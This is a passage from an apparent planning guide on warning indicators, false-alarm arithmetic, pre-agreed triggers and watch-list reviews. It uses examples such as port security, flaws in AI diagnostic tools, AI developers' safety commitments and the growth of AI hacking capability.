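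*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* urges agencies to test techniques in rigorous trials instead of assuming that an imperfect technique is better than nothing. A planner could run a small trial by giving two teams the records available before a past disaster, with the names changed. Only one team would use the technique, and the planner would compare how many of the real warning signs each team found.

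### Flags and gates

Threatcasting groups make similar lists when they work backwards from their stories to find gates, which defenders control, and flags, which defenders can only watch for. According to Brown, groups often list the flags in the order they expect them to appear, and they name the people who control any gates the client doesn't.

A port that wanted to watch for the misbehaving appliances might choose two flags:

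- Manufacturers start selling refrigerators that order and pay for food without asking the owner.
- Freight companies let software change the order of deliveries without a person's approval.

It might also choose two gates:

- The port buys a spare radiation detector.
- The port holds all containers whenever it has no working detector.

Whether something is a flag or a gate depends on who is planning. The port's second flag is a freight company handing decisions to software. For the freight company this is a gate, because the company can stop it and the port cannot.

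Planners should link each warning sign to a response and work out how long that response takes. If a spare detector takes six months to arrive, the port should order it when freight companies announce the new software, because it will be too late once refrigerators flood the system with orders.

### What makes an indicator useful

Artner and colleagues describe indicators as observable phenomena that analysts choose in advance and review periodically. Two people could look at the same freight software and disagree about whether it is becoming more powerful, so that doesn't qualify. Analysts could instead check whether the freight company's contract still requires a manager to approve changes of priority, which anyone with the contract can verify.

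A useful indicator also appears early enough for someone to act. In the appliance story, a broken detector is a clear sign of danger, but it leaves only hours to respond.

A warning sign should also be specific to the path. Milk orders rise before every holiday, so a rise alone means little. A sudden rise in orders from refrigerators that are already full would be much harder to explain innocently. Early signs tend to be less specific than late ones. Self-ordering refrigerators may go on sale years before an attack, but they will go on sale whether or not anyone is planning one. Planners therefore need early signs to prompt cheap preparations and late ones to prompt urgent action.

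Finally, a named person has to check the indicator on set dates, and a deputy has to cover absences. If "the security team" is responsible, each member may assume that a colleague has checked it.

Software can do some of the checking. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) identifies tracking indicators as one of the two most promising uses of AI in warning about conflicts. It also notes that such events are rare and the records inconsistent. AI has improved a great deal since the report came out in April 2025, but even a better model has few past cases to learn from.

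### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the health ministry thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its AI doctors have a dangerous flaw. It sets an alarm to go off when the AI and the laboratory disagree unusually often. The alarm goes off in 90% of cases where there is a flaw and 5% of cases where there isn't.

Even after an alarm, the probability of a flaw is only about 1.8%. Imagine 100,000 ministries in the same position. A flaw exists in 100 of them, and the alarm goes off in 90 of those. It also goes off in 4,995 of the 99,900 ministries without a flaw, so only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real.

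A second indicator can change the ministry's assessment. For example, the ministry might check whether more babies are dying at home after the AI has sent them away. The table assumes that each further indicator is as reliable as the first and independent of it.

| What the ministry has seen | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.1% |
| The first indicator stays silent | 0.01% |
| One alarm | 1.8% |
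| Two alarms | 24% |
| Three alarms | 85% |

The two indicators need to be independent. If both use results from the same laboratory, one faulty machine could set off both. If the second alarm goes off in half of the cases where the first is false, two alarms raise the probability to only about 3%.

Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching every real case. If the first indicator caught 100% of flaws instead of 90%, the probability of a flaw after an alarm would rise from 1.8% to 2.0%. If it still caught 90% but gave a false alarm in 0.5% of cases instead of 5%, the probability would rise to about 15%.

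The ministry can estimate the 5% from its records of ordinary months. The 90% is harder to estimate, because no one has ever found such a flaw. The ministry could test it by planting errors in a copy of the data and seeing whether the alarm goes off.

### Cheap responses to weak signals

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Suppose that stopping a flaw now would save $200 million and that switching off the AI across the country would cost $20 million. Switching it off is worthwhile only if the probability of a flaw is above 10%. The ministry should therefore leave the AI on after one alarm, when the probability is 1.8%, but switch it off after two independent alarms, when the probability is 24%.

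Repeating the laboratory tests for 500 recent patients might cost $50,000. If this check is as reliable as the first indicator and independent of it, it is worth about $1.9 million on average, because the ministry can use the result to decide whether to take the expensive step. A weak signal is therefore a good reason to look again, warn doctors or put a supplier on standby, but not to close hospitals.

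The effort of responding also matters because false alarms are common. If a team checks 20 indicators every month and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, it will get about 12 false alarms a year. If each threat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being under way in any month, a real alarm will come about once in five years. If every alarm means an emergency meeting, staff will soon stop taking alarms seriously, but a half-hour check once a month is easy to keep up. Software that watched 1,000 such indicators would produce about 50 false alarms a month, so automation makes it more important to remove unreliable indicators.

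### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger combines an indicator with a threshold and an action. It is best to agree on triggers while nothing is happening, because once an alarm goes off, the people who would have to pay for the response have a reason to explain it away. The ministry's triggers might read:

"If the AI and the laboratory disagree on more than 2% of diagnoses of fatal conditions in babies in any month, the chief medical officer orders a recheck within three days. If the recheck confirms the problem, clinics stop using the AI for babies within 24 hours."

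AI developers use similar rules, known as if-then commitments, in their safety frameworks. If a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further. In its first framework, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, a decision that critics cited in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would not make new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse improved. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. A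 voluntary delay may be just as safe in a given month as the binding rule Anthropic gave up, but it is harder for outsiders to plan around.

Thresholds are still in use, but crossing one does not necessarily stop a release. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its framework. It released the model in November with safeguards against misuse, and the AI Security Institute's tests in December supported the rating.

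Planners can learn from both cases to ask what action a threshold requires and who can change the rule. A trigger is more dependable if the person who would lose out when it is applied cannot rewrite it alone. If an action is temporary, the rule should also state what would end it. For example, "until the filters block 99% of a fixed set of test attacks" leaves less room for argument than "until the filters improve".

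### Claude Mythos Preview: from speculation to planning

AI hacking is a good example of how fast a threat can move from "watch" to "prepare", though it was never an outlier, because people had written about it for years. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software.

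Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. An organization outside Project Glasswing that began planning in April had about two months before that release. By December, newer models could take over a much harder test network.

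Before the restricted release, the most useful public indicator was probably the length of the security tasks that AI could complete. By February, two months before the release, the AI Security Institute had shortened its estimate of how long that length took to double. Anyone following the estimate would have known that progress was speeding up, but not that a jump was coming.

Another indicator, the first complete takeover of a simulated company network, was specific, but the news came out in the same month as the model. Anthropic's internal tests presumably showed the jump earlier, but outsiders could not see the results. Governments or large software companies could ask developers to share such results before release.

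Epoch AI's finding also suggests tracking the discovery of flaws separately from their exploitation, because the two call for different responses. If AI gets better at exploiting known flaws, organizations need to install patches faster. If it gets better at finding new ones, software companies need to search their own products before attackers do.

A planner who had extended the trend would have expected this level of exploitation in about November. The trigger therefore has to be early enough to allow for surprises. If an organization needs six months to prepare and wants to allow for a jump of seven months, its trigger should go off 13 months before the trend reaches the dangerous level. At the Institute's February rate, a doubling every 4.7 months, the length of tasks AI can complete grows almost sevenfold in 13 months. An organization worried about tasks that take an expert 40 hours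 should therefore start preparing when AI can complete tasks of about six hours.

### Reviewing the watch list

A team should review the whole watch list at least once a year, and outliers that depend on the limits of AI every few months and after each major model release. Each review should end in one of four decisions.

| Decision | When to choose it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Promote to "study" or "prepare" | A trigger goes off, a missing step becomes possible, or a useful measure becomes cheap | The observation, its date and the new estimate |
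| Merge with another outlier | The same indicators and measures cover both | Both original stories, and any step that only one contains |
| Keep watching | Nothing relevant has changed | Who checked, and what they looked at |
| Retire | A specialist shows that a necessary step cannot happen, or an existing measure blocks every known path | The fact that would reopen the case |

A year without alarms is not enough reason to stop tracking an outlier. If the ministry's alarm doesn't go off, the chance that the AI has a flaw today falls to about 1 in 9,500, but the next update could introduce a new flaw. Repeated false alarms are a reason to replace the indicator, but not to stop tracking the threat.

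Merging entries shortens the list but can erase the detail that made an outlier worth keeping. The appliance story and a story about bribed inspectors might both end with a dirty bomb passing through a port. A spare detector helps only with the first, so the merged entry has to keep both paths.

Reviewers can also be a source of error. *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a US Defense Intelligence Agency training manual, warns that analysts who cover the same subject for a long time may miss the significance of small changes. If the rate of disagreement between the AI and the laboratory rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, no single month looks alarming, but after two years the rate has risen by 2.4 points. Reviewers should compare each figure with the one from when the watch began, and someone new to the subject should occasionally join them.

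DIA also recommends recording how analysts judged each piece of evidence, so that recent reports do not make them forget earlier concerns. It advises reviewing the evidence periodically so that weak judgements do not come to be treated as facts. On a watch list, "a specialist thought trading limits would probably stop the crash" can easily become "trading limits would stop the crash" after two or three reviews. Copying the original wording into each new review prevents this.

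To judge whether the list is worth the effort, a team can borrow the questions that Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, found agencies asking about their analysis: whether it met professional standards, whether it was accurate and whether it made a difference to a decision. Riehle considers none of them perfect. For outliers, accuracy may take decades to judge, so the record of decisions is the most practical evidence. An entry can be short, as in this invented example:

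"June 2027: The scenario 'AI doctors with a hidden flaw' was promoted from 'watch' to 'study' because the health ministry has proposed letting AI diagnose patients without a doctor in two regions, which was the missing step in the story. The deputy chief medical officer will report by September on how many diagnoses could be checked by laboratories. One reviewer disagreed with the promotion because the proposal excludes babies. The scenario will return to 'watch' if the ministry withdraws the proposal."
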